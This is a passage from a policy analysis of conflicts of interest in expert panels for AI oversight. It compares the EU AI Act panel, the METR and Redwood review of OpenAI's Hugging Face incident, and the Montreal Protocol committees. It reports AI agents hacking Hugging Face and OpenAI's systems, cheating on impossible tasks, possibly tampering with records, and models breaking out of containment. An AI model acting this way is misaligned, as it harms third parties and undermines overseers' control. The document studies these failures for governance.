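The European Commission's published list has 49 nationals of EU and EEA countries and 11 of other countries, one short of the maximum of 12. The United States, Britain and Canada have two each, and Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine have one each. Switzerland belongs to EFTA but not to the EEA, so its member counts among the 11. Every EU country has at least one member, and seven have the maximum of three. Of the 30 countries with a reserved place, only Liechtenstein has no member.

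According to the Commission, most members work in academia and the rest in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. Public announcements identify the workplaces of thirteen members, of whom twelve are academics and one works for a non-profit. ELLIS (2026), a network of European AI researchers, names ten of the academics, all at universities or research institutes. The University of Cambridge adds the other two, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2026), a non-profit, adds one of its own research scientists. This count probably overstates the academic share, because universities tend to publicise such appointments.

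At least three panel members used to work for AI developers: Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI, and Karl Tuyls at Google DeepMind. At least three work or have worked for evaluators (outside organisations that test models or investigate incidents): Marius Hobbhahn and Charlotte Stix at Apollo Research, and Hjalmar Wijk at METR. These counts cover only members whose careers are well known, so the true numbers may be higher.

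It is harder to say how many members receive developers' money. The Commission publishes the declarations but no total, and even a careful count of the answers could mislead. The form covers support for the applicant's whole "research entity", so a philosopher whose university has a company grant for its engineering faculty should answer yes if the term means the university, but can answer no if it means the research group. A useful count would have to separate money for the expert's own work from money that went to a colleague.

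Nationality is a poor guide to where members work, as it was on the UN panel. The Egyptian, Ukrainian and Chinese members, Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Zhijing Jin, all have posts at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, and Jin also works at the University of Toronto. ELLIS lists Jin as "Representing China", although all sixty members serve in a personal capacity and the Chinese government had no formal part in choosing any of them. That government would be unlikely to accept an academic who works in Canada and Germany as its representative on a treaty panel.

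The EU also has no limit on the number of panel members from one employer. Three members, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, belong to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre, and two others used to. The five come from five countries, so the nationality cap did not affect them. The UN's cap of two per affiliation would have excluded one of the three current members at Cambridge and one of the three at the Max Planck institute.

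### What the employment ban misses

The ban covers the expert's own jobs and contracts during the term. The form covers many other ties, but an official decides whether any of them should exclude the expert.

| Tie to a developer | Does the ban cover it? | Would the form reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| A current job or consultancy | Yes | Yes |
| A job that ended the week before the application | No | Yes |
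| Shares kept from that job | No | Yes, above €10,000 or with 5% of the votes |
| A grant to the expert's laboratory | Probably not, if the university signed the contract | Yes, if within five years |
| Work that the expert's employer, an evaluator, does for a developer | Probably not | Partly: the employer appears, its customers may not |
| A spouse's job | No | Yes |
| Hopes of a job after the term | No | Unlikely |

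The regulation sets no cooling-off period. An engineer could leave a developer, apply to the panel days later and keep shares in the company. The engineer would declare the shares, and the Commission could refuse the appointment or keep the engineer away from that company's models, but no rule requires it to do either. A member is also free to join a developer the day after the term ends, which gives an expert who hopes to do so a reason to be lenient with developers.

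Evaluators are a harder case, because their staff are among the few outsiders who work closely with frontier models. An evaluator that sells tests to a developer depends on it for income, and even one that works for free depends on it for access. Neither kind of dependence makes the evaluator's employees contractors of the developer. Some evaluators also work for the regulator. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had hired outside specialists, including METR, to help it spot signs of models evading human oversight. The regulation addresses panel members whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model, but not Commission contracts held by a member's employer.

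An employment ban also does not cover indirect ties, such as those through the donors whom Ahmed linked to the UN panel. The EU's form covers support from non-profit bodies as well as companies, so it might reveal the donor, but not what else the donor had paid for.

A shared outlook is harder to write rules about. Colleagues from one centre may have read the same papers and formed the same worries, and people who study catastrophic risks from AI tend to know one another. Bengio is also a member of this panel, so a government that distrusted his judgement would encounter him here, on the UN's panel and in the International AI Safety Report. The form asks whether applicants have held a position in which they defended an opinion in the field, but almost any good candidate has, and a panel of people with no opinions about AI risk would not be very useful.

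The Irish Council for Civil Liberties wanted the Commission to be much stricter. Its letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), argues that AI companies have spent years buying influence in universities and think tanks, so officials cannot manage conflicts of interest and must eliminate them. It also argues that if the panel is not objectively impartial, companies will be able to overturn decisions that rely on it, as a drug company did in a case against the Commission and the European Medicines Agency in March 2024. This is a good reason for caution even if every expert behaves perfectly, because a court can object to the appearance of bias.

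The letter is less convincing about the supply of neutral experts. It quotes an American official who said that truly neutral academic experts were becoming rare, then assures the Commission that it will easily find them because European governments fund the best academics. Public funding does make some professors independent of companies, but it doesn't give them knowledge of how a developer runs a computing cluster.

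Zenner, by contrast, thinks some industry ties are acceptable if enough members have none and the panel is impartial as a group. He argues that the best people in AI often have some contact with industry, through grants, policy work or contracts to attack models and find their weaknesses. He also wanted the panel to include outside evaluators and people in their twenties and thirties who were working on frontier models, and warned against a panel of retirees.

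Zenner seems right about who has the knowledge, and a strict ban on former staff and evaluators would remove most of the people who could spot a false account. The argument about group impartiality is weaker, because three people may do the reading and two of them might have the same tie. The Commission can prevent that by choosing each team carefully, but the public cannot check that it has. The regulation requires it to publish declarations, opinions and rules of procedure, but not who worked on each task or who stepped aside.

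The EU's compromise looks reasonable for an advisory panel because it allows experts with recent experience but excludes current employees. The ban is based on the assumption that such ties change how experts vote, which is a separate question.

### The first six months

The European Commission's press release on the appointments, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), also announced an Advisory Forum whose members include companies. Industry can therefore speak there without having a vote on the scientific panel, much as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had proposed for the UN. ICCL had suggested the forum as a place for experts with conflicts of interest. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the panel's chair and vice-chair, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Nicolas Moës, took part in the forum's meeting on 16 November.

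On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, about incidents in which companies had lost control of their models. The agenda also covered how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that members then contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked both companies about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, including whether the case had affected the EU and what the company had changed since.

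The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. Members discussed the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and other social harms, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Commission mentions no qualified alert in its account.

This is a quick start for a new body, and the questions were sensible. But asking a company for a list of incidents is the easy part of the job because it doesn't require impartiality. Impartiality will matter when somebody has to decide whether the answers are complete. The Commission has not said which members wrote the questions, or whether former OpenAI staff and people from evaluators took part.

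### Quotas between rivals

The EU can reserve four-fifths of the seats for Europeans because it does not need anyone else's consent. American and Chinese companies must accept its rules to sell in Europe, and their governments did not have to approve the panel's members. The quotas settle a dispute among European states, which want a fair share of the seats but mostly agree about the companies under examination, few of which are European.

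A treaty between the United States and China would have no such home side. If it gave every party a seat, sixty places might not be enough, and most would go to countries that have never trained a frontier model. If it instead reserved four-fifths of sixty seats for the two powers in equal shares, each would have 24, leaving 12 for everyone else. If the experts voted with their governments, either side would need seven of those twelve to reach a majority of 31. Both governments would then concentrate on choosing the twelve, and would look most closely at people such as a Canadian or Singaporean expert with a grant from an American company.

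A treaty body could more easily adopt some of the EU's other rules. It could publish experts' declarations of interest, keep a reserve list and check for conflicts again in each case. But the Commission does the checking for the EU, and all the member states already accept its authority. The United States and China would first have to agree on who would do the checking.

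## Outside reviewers of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

The UN and the EU each chose their own experts, but after the best-known AI accident of 2026, the company responsible, OpenAI, chose the investigators. In July, around 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face's systems, an incident the UN panel later assessed. OpenAI disclosed the attack that month and engaged two American non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the agents had behaved.

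### Seven questions and six days

OpenAI asked for the review, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its own findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The outside reviewers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked under contract to METR. Wijk also sits on the EU's panel.

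Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from the team's own report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The two sides agreed on seven questions on 29 July. METR had published its own list of questions for such an investigation a day earlier, and six of the seven resemble items on it. They concern which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, and whether they collaborated or hid their actions.

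OpenAI asked for the seventh question, whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The answer was largely yes, because an estimated 30 to 40% of the test's target programs were impossible to hack in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The question was sensible but also convenient for OpenAI, because the answer puts some of the blame on the test's design.

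The agreement left out three items from METR's list: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how their training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. The reviewers could therefore say a lot about the agents but very little about whether OpenAI had been careless, and a treaty panel would be judging the company.

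OpenAI also set the review period, 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The cut-off weakened even the evidence for the period under review. Agents may have gained the ability to alter the message records by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied them. METR thought tampering unlikely but could not rule it out, partly because it had no transcripts from after 13 July.

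OpenAI gave the reviewers more time and data than it first planned. It had planned for them to spend two days on its premises. OpenAI selected the first 80 or so transcripts they received, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. It later provided about 200 more and, late on the last day, the full set of messages between agents. After the reviewers wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, OpenAI invited them back.

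On their second visit, the reviewers tested how much relevant activity their transcripts missed. They drew 100 messages at random and found that 15 concerned the Hugging Face attack, but the transcripts included three of the agents that had written those 15. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the selected transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the reviewers back again and provided 1,196 transcripts, gathered by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. METR believes that the agents in this final set account for well over 95% of the relevant activity on that board.

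This is a good argument for including technical experts on a panel. A panel of lawyers might well have accepted the first 285 transcripts, even if nobody had lied to them. But the reviewers got the rest only because OpenAI agreed to provide it, and a company accused of breaking a treaty would not be inclined to do the same.

After six days, the reviewers had spoken to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth but had not been able to query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists what METR thinks outside experts should have in serious cases, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse training data.

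### An analyst from the accused company

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the reviewers had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. METR found that the model often sided with the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it did not say explicitly that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

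Conflict-of-interest rules for experts were written with people in mind and do not cover the software an expert relies on, though perhaps they should. A panel that has a few weeks to review a year of data-centre logs will need AI to read them. China would be unlikely to trust a reading by GPT-5.6, and the United States would presumably distrust one by an Alibaba model. In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the review's page on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether METR could have used another company's model, or an open one whose internal workings researchers can inspect. A treaty could require at least two models from different countries, though this would mean more work when they disagree.

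### Who had the last word on the text

METR could describe the review's scope and terms in general, and OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The private version had more than a hundred verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so the reviewers paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and in response the reviewers made corrections and revised the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text notes.

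METR explains in a footnote that it depends on good working relationships with companies. During the review, it was aware that it might give developers a reason not to invite investigators next time, and this affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its substantive findings. METR deserves credit for the admission, but the conflict of interest it describes would disqualify an arbitrator, and such a conflict can affect a review without any threat from OpenAI.

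Several LessWrong readers thought a review on these terms should not be called "independent". One praised the reviewers' work but wrote that their future access, and their free use of OpenAI's models, depended entirely on the company's goodwill. The same reader wanted reviewers to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that American air accident investigators have, by law if necessary. Another reader replied to the critics that OpenAI had let the team return twice.

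### Money, access and colleagues

METR accepted no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 worth of free credits to run OpenAI's models. That is a small sum for METR, which in August 2026 announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. OpenAI's influence over METR comes from controlling access, which no donor can supply.

METR has tightened its rules on donations. Its founder, Beth Barnes, was once open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they made up less than half of METR's funding and did not come from senior decision-makers, as she wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*. METR now refuses any donation made by AI company employees or at their direction, according to its *Why donate?*. It also commits to reducing conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports on companies.

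METR discloses that its donors include foundations, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and the British government's AI Security Institute, and that it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It has received some money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in OpenAI's rival Anthropic. This is the sort of indirect tie that Ahmed's article raised about the UN panel, and a ban on employees' donations does not cover it.

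Redwood has received much of its funding from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) notes that taking no payment for the review was standard policy and mentions no other ties. Greenblatt had led a well-known 2024 study of Anthropic's model Claude with Anthropic researchers. I would not call that damning, but a treaty panel's declaration form should reveal it.

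METR had another reason to be cautious about this case. On 26 June it had published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and about two weeks later copies of the model joined the attack. An auditor may be slow to find faults that its own earlier examination missed, which accountants call a self-review threat. The seven questions did not cover METR's evaluation, so the problem probably did little harm here. A treaty body could avoid it by sending a different evaluator.

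The investigators could also give their opinions in public. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published the same week as the report, one of them called the incident "a major warning shot" and stressed that this was a personal view. Such posts are normal for researchers, but a government that lost a case before a treaty panel would quote a panelist's post for years.

People move easily between these organisations. Greenblatt is now on METR's technical staff, and Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR. Government testing institutes recruit from the same group. Britain's AI Security Institute gave senior posts to Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI. Paul Christiano, the first head of AI safety at its American counterpart, had worked at OpenAI and then founded the research centre from which METR split off.

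A government institute can pay its staff from taxes, which removes one worry about developers' influence, but it has more trouble than METR in competing for staff. Even METR, with its donors, has to bid against developers for staff, as Barnes acknowledges. In a dispute between states, an institute's staff also work for one of the parties or for a close ally of one.

### Three dismissals

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said that an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this account and accuse the company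 of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

Korbak had worked at Britain's AI Security Institute and Balesni at the evaluator Apollo Research, so both knew what evaluators need to ask. OpenAI may still have had good grounds, since developers have secrets worth protecting and employees who are allowed to talk to an evaluator are not automatically allowed to tell it everything.

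The effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who is right. A cautious engineer who had read only OpenAI's version would still hesitate to answer an evaluator's question without a manager present. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Reluctance to speak matters a good deal for a treaty, because the first panels would depend heavily on interviews and whistleblowers. In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, treats the case as evidence against self-regulation.

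OpenAI set formal rules for conversations with staff in its next round of outside reviews. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November the company signed up Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes narrower terms. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. According to Sydney Von Arx, who founded another safety research group, none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI says assessors may ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

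Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms. They protect the company against gossip, but they would make a whistleblower's testimony nearly useless when it was most needed.

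### Letting a company choose

The best argument for letting a company pick its reviewer is that a review takes place. No inspectorate had the power and the staff to send three specialists into OpenAI within weeks. METR and Redwood published their 91-page report 44 days after the last day it covered, on the same day that OpenAI published its own 37-page report. A company that trusts its reviewers will also show them things it would go to court to keep from a regulator.

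OpenAI also did not punish METR for an embarrassing report. In October, METR published the results of a further three weeks in which one of its employees and one of Redwood's attacked OpenAI's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. The November agreements followed, and they covered longer periods than the August review. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited its work.

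But it is hard to learn much from OpenAI's tolerance of unflattering findings about its agents, because the company had excluded its own conduct from the August review. Nobody outside knows how OpenAI would have treated a reviewer who found its managers negligent, because no reviewer was allowed to investigate them.

When developers choose their evaluators, they also shape the whole pool of evaluators over time. A rule against bias in individual reviewers would not prevent this, because it can happen even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose ten evaluators differ slightly in how severely they write, and a developer invites back the five it finds easiest to work with. Those five get the experience, the data and the reputation, and in a few years they are the only ones qualified for a treaty roster.

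Goodfire shows how close a reviewer's relationship with a company can become. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's help may be excellent for safety, but an arbitrator would have to step down if one party had recently tried to buy their firm.

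### Licences and standards

Evaluators have begun to write common rules, such as AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to document its working conditions under AEF-1 and to publish which requests for access OpenAI granted and which it refused. This lets readers judge how much weight a finding deserves, but OpenAI can still approve each member of Transluce's team, screen them for conflicts of interest, and bar publication of results on models that it uses only internally.

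OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. The company had earlier published seven principles for assessors, which include time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Security researchers routinely grant such time for a software flaw, but if the finding were that a company broke a treaty, the delay would mostly give the company time to prepare its defence.

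Financial auditing has a more developed compromise. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, a listed American company must have an auditor, which it still selects and pays, but its independent directors make the choice instead of its managers. The lead partner must hand over after five years. A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive worked on that audit for the firm within the previous year. Transluce's agreement slightly resembles this arrangement, because a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings and hear complaints about access, but OpenAI still decides what the assessors may see.

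Licensing would let a government decide who is fit to evaluate, but American lawmakers have not settled whether to require it. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Licensing could set minimum standards for competence, security and funding, and a regulator could withdraw the licence of an evaluator that was too lenient with the organisations it evaluated. But licensing could also shut out small new evaluators when there are few evaluators of any size.

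A national licence would not be enough for a treaty. The five organisations that have reviewed OpenAI or are about to are American or British, and a Chinese developer could object to all of them. An American developer would have similar objections to a Shanghai laboratory licensed by Beijing. The two governments would have to recognise each other's licences or set up a joint body to issue them, and in either case the accused company should no longer choose which licensed evaluator reviews it. It could still object on limited grounds, for instance that an evaluator works for a competitor.

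## The ozone treaty's industry experts

The EU bars AI companies' employees from its expert panel. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, takes the opposite approach. Employees of the companies it regulates are full members of its expert committees, and some of them chair one. Takeshi Eriguchi, who co-chairs the committee on medical and chemical uses, is a senior manager at AGC, a Japanese manufacturer of several controlled chemicals, according to a public declaration in UNEP's *Medical and Chemical TOC Members*. (UNEP is the United Nations Environment Programme.)

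The treaty has still worked well. A State Department official testified in the House Committee on Agriculture's *Review the Methyl Bromide Critical Use Exemption Process Under the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that the United States had phased out nearly 97% of its consumption of the controlled chemicals by 2005. If an AI treaty could use developers' engineers in the same way, it would solve most of its staffing problem.

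### Replacing halon

The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel advises the member states, known as the parties, on which uses of a chemical could be replaced with alternatives. Five technical committees do most of the detailed work, which involves practical questions such as whether a new gas will put out a fire in an aircraft engine and what it would cost to install. In the early years, hardly anyone could answer these questions except the people who made, bought or insured the equipment.

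Halons are gases that put out fires without soaking their surroundings. They protected computer rooms, aircraft and warships, and because lives depended on them, the original treaty set only vague future limits on their use. In 1989 the parties set up a halons committee, which the National Academies' *Fire Suppression Substitutes and Alternatives to Halon for U.S. Navy Applications* (1997) calls the catalyst for efforts around the world. Computer manufacturers confirmed that water sprinklers could protect most of their equipment, although halon advertisements had claimed otherwise. Insurers agreed to offer their best rates to buildings without halon. Telephone companies reduced their need for halon by switching to cable materials that would not burn.

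When a computer manufacturer and an insurer both accept sprinklers in place of halon, their agreement is much better evidence than a sprinkler company's word, and a panel of professors could not have supplied it. The manufacturer knows what water does to its machines and doesn't sell halon, and the insurer has to pay if the sprinklers fail.

In 1994, developed countries stopped producing and importing new halon 1301, one of the main types, according to Jensen Hughes, a fire-engineering firm that employs one of the committee's co-chairs. Governments could apply for exemptions for that year, but UNEP reported that none was necessary because stockpiled and recycled halon would cover the essential uses. Aircraft still carry halon 1301, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (2026) expects the supply to run out around 2035, give or take four years.

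### Nomination, declaration and recusal

The parties adopted the current rules in 2012, in UNEP's *Decision XXIV/8*. Governments nominate the members of the main panel, and the parties jointly appoint them for up to four years at a time. The co-chairs of each technical committee choose its members, but only after consulting the candidate's government. The panel publishes a list of the skills it lacks so that governments know whom to look for.

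Members serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from a government or a company. A party's current representative cannot be a member, but a government employee can. Bella Maranion, one of the main panel's three co-chairs, works full-time for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to UNEP's *TEAP Members*.

Under the 2012 rules, a conflict of interest is a current interest that a reasonable person would think significantly impairs a member's objectivity or gives someone an unfair advantage, or appears to. The interests of a partner or dependant count too. Members have to declare a job in the industry, but the job is not automatically a conflict. Past interests stop counting once they can no longer reasonably affect the work, so there is no fixed cooling-off period. A pending job application counts, but the possibility of applying does not. Strong opinions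 don't count either, and the committees are supposed to balance members with different views and employers.

Members update their declarations every year and within 30 days of any material change. They must also disclose who pays for their participation. UNEP publishes the declarations. Members may withhold information to protect national security or commercial secrets, but they must say they are doing so and stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics.

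A member with a conflict may have to leave the discussion entirely, or may join the discussion but not the decision. Even a fully recused member can answer colleagues' questions, so the committee doesn't lose the member's knowledge. When consultation fails, recusing a member of the main panel takes the votes of three-quarters of the other members, currently 15 of 20. Dismissing a member takes two-thirds of the whole panel, currently 14 of 21, which is one vote fewer than recusal.

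### Who serves

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel publishes each member's employer and country. The table counts members in May 2026. The company column excludes people who appear to run their own consultancies, so its figures are approximate. Committee co-chairs appear twice because they also sit on the main panel.

| Body | Members | Company employees | From the United States | From China | From developing countries, including China |
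|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main panel | 21 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Foams | 19 | 15 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fire suppression | 20 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Medical and chemical uses | 39 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 16 |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | 42 | 14 | 7 | 4 | 18 |
| Methyl bromide | 15 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

Employees of American and Chinese companies already work together on these committees. DuPont and Wanhua Chemical each have an employee on the foams committee. The refrigeration committee includes staff from Carrier, Trane, Daikin and Haier, which compete to sell air conditioners.

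Members do this work unpaid, although those on the main panel may spend up to half their working time on it. The treaty's trust fund has traditionally covered travel for experts from developing countries, while those from richer countries find their own funding, usually from an employer. This favours people whose companies see some benefit in sending them. Employer support is shrinking, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel reports that some companies now refuse to pay for travel or give staff time off for meetings.

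### The methyl bromide dispute

Farmers use methyl bromide gas to kill pests in the soil, and millers use it to clear insects from flour mills. Developed countries had to give it up by 2005, except for "critical" uses with no technically and economically feasible alternative. Governments requested exemptions, the methyl bromide committee assessed the requests, and the parties decided. The committee was therefore judging each country's claims about its own industry, which is closer to a treaty dispute than anything the halons committee did.

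For 2005, after the deadline, the United States asked for 9,921 tonnes, or 39% of what it had used in 1991. That was nearly 30% more than the 7,674 tonnes it had used in 2002, according to EPA data reported by the campaign group PANNA.

Government employees were a more obvious problem on this committee than company employees. UNEP's *Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee* (2004) lists 39 members. Two worked for fumigation businesses, and five worked for the EPA or the US Department of Agriculture, the two agencies that prepared the American request. The committee sorted interests into thirteen types, from working for an applicant to being a citizen of the applicant's country. Members had to declare all of these except citizenship. Those who had helped to develop a request, or had a financial or professional interest in the result, had to leave the discussion.

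At the House hearing in March 2005, American farm groups and politicians complained mostly about other countries. Representative Tim Holden pointed out that some of the countries objecting to American exemptions competed with American farmers. He also complained that a handful of people unaccountable to US citizens decided the requests, without transparency or appeal. Daniel Botts of the Florida Fruit and Vegetable Association said committee members judged Florida's needs by their experience at home, where conditions were different. James Bair, who represented grain millers, had been thrown out of treaty meetings while trying to listen from the back row.

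The parties approved more than 90% of the United States' request for 2005, so the results were not especially hostile to it. Environmentalists worried about the opposite kind of influence. PANNA quotes David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council praising the committee for "standing its ground" against American officials who called its conclusions arbitrary. Gareau (2010) argues that industry interests dominated civil society's representation in ozone politics, especially where the science was uncertain, and that the United States had little economic incentive to give up methyl bromide.

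The parties had begun to change the process a year before the hearing. In March 2004, in UNEP's *Decision Ex.I/5*, they ordered a review of the committee's procedures, conflict-of-interest forms and membership. Only about 30% of the members came from developing countries. UNEP's *Review of the working procedures and terms of reference* describes the reforms that followed that November. A government whose request the committee wanted to cut could now send more evidence and ask for a reassessment. The committee had to explain each cut and cite evidence that an alternative worked in similar circumstances. It also had to submit its standard assumptions to the parties for approval every year. New members needed practical experience, and where candidates were equally good, those from developing countries had priority. The parties also agreed that members should declare their interests, but put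 off deciding on the form.

These reforms dealt reasonably well with the complaints about fairness, mainly by making the committee explain its reasoning. They did not remove anyone because of their employer or nationality. American requests for 2010 fell to 15.7% of the 1991 level, according to *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*. The committee received its last request from any country in 2025, twenty years after the deadline.

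### When competing interests offset each other

The case for letting industry employees vote is that their interests conflict. A company that sells a substitute will be tempted to exaggerate how well it works, but a rival with another product will look for its faults, and a customer who would have to use it will ask about the cost. If all three sit on the committee, anyone who makes a false claim faces people with both the knowledge and a motive to expose it. Measurement is needed to show whether these interests really cancel out in experts' judgements, but the theory explains a good deal about the ozone committees.

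It requires companies on both sides of the question, and the ozone treaty created many that gained from a phase-out. The State Department told the House committee that by 2005 the trade in ozone-safe American products and technologies was worth an estimated $10 billion. The 15 company employees on today's foams committee come from 13 companies, so no single company can do much to steer the committee's advice.

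Rivalry between companies doesn't help when they all want the same thing. Regulators in Europe are considering broad restrictions on PFAS, a large family of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals that includes many of the substitutes. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel warns that the European proposal could ban critical alternatives to halon. The warning may well be correct, but AGC and its American competitor Chemours both make fluorinated chemicals and have employees on the committees, and neither has an obvious reason to play down the harm a ban could do.

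The committees also dealt with facts that outsiders could check. Any competent laboratory can repeat a fire test, and scientists can measure halon in the atmosphere. The fire suppression committee's model of halon emissions still agrees well with those measurements, most recently for 2024. Methyl bromide was harder to settle. Bair told the House committee that replacing the chemicals in refrigerators was an engineering problem, because the physics of a compressor stays the same, whereas insects, weather and soil keep changing. Bair had an interest in saying so, but the point is fair. A successful trial in Spain did not prove much about a tomato field in Florida, so more depended on members' judgement, and there was more room for suspicion about their nationality.

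Finally, the parties to the treaty kept the power to decide. The panel does not recommend policy or judge the merit of national plans, and the parties could reject its advice on exemptions. A biased member might distort a report but could not grant an exemption for methyl bromide. This made it less risky to include experts with industry ties, and a government disappointed by the panel's advice could still argue its case to the parties.

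### Rival AI developers

Competition between frontier AI developers would not balance a panel's interests in a dispute over a training run. When a committee compares fire-fighting gases, some of its members' companies will gain from a favourable finding and others will lose, so their interests can offset each other. When a panel decides whether one developer broke a treaty, the accused company's employees have to step aside, and the remaining industry members all work for competitors that would benefit from a guilty verdict. Those members might instead go easy on the accused because they fear a similar investigation, but that would also push them all in the same direction.

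National rivalry makes this worse. If the accused developer is Chinese, most of its competitors with comparable experience are American, so their commercial and national interests coincide, much as they did when American growers suspected foreign competitors over methyl bromide. Some companies, such as those selling monitoring equipment, would gain from limits on AI, but few employ anyone who has trained a frontier model.

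The facts are also harder to check, because a secret training run leaves nothing in the atmosphere for scientists to measure and the accused company holds most of the records. Re-running part of a declared workload and taking power readings would help, but outsiders cannot repeat the whole workload as they can repeat a fire test. Secrecy would also cause problems within the panel. Under the ozone rules, an engineer who withheld information about work for a developer would have to stay out of all related discussions, where the engineer would be most useful.

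An AI treaty could easily copy the rule that leaves the decision to the parties, but the rule would be less useful there. The ozone treaty had more than 160 parties by 2005, so a country whose request failed was one party among many. In a treaty between two powers, the accused government would hold half the votes and could block any finding against its own company.

Company engineers could still be full members of a standing committee that answers general questions before any dispute begins. It could estimate how efficiently a good team runs a cluster, or how much tuning can improve an existing model. The parties could approve these estimates each year, as they approved the methyl bromide committee's assumptions. A separate panel without company employees could then apply them to individual cases. If that panel needed more help, it could consult company staff without giving them a vote, as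 air accident investigators do.

Even here, the developers would all benefit if the estimate of normal efficiency were too low, because each would have more room to hide a training run among its customers' queries. None of them would have much reason to correct the estimate. Chip designers might, because they want buyers to believe their chips can do a lot of work, and so might large customers who pay for computing by the hour. Chip designers and large customers would have the same role that computer manufacturers and insurers had for halon, although they also do a lot of business with the developers.

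## Manufacturers in air accident investigations

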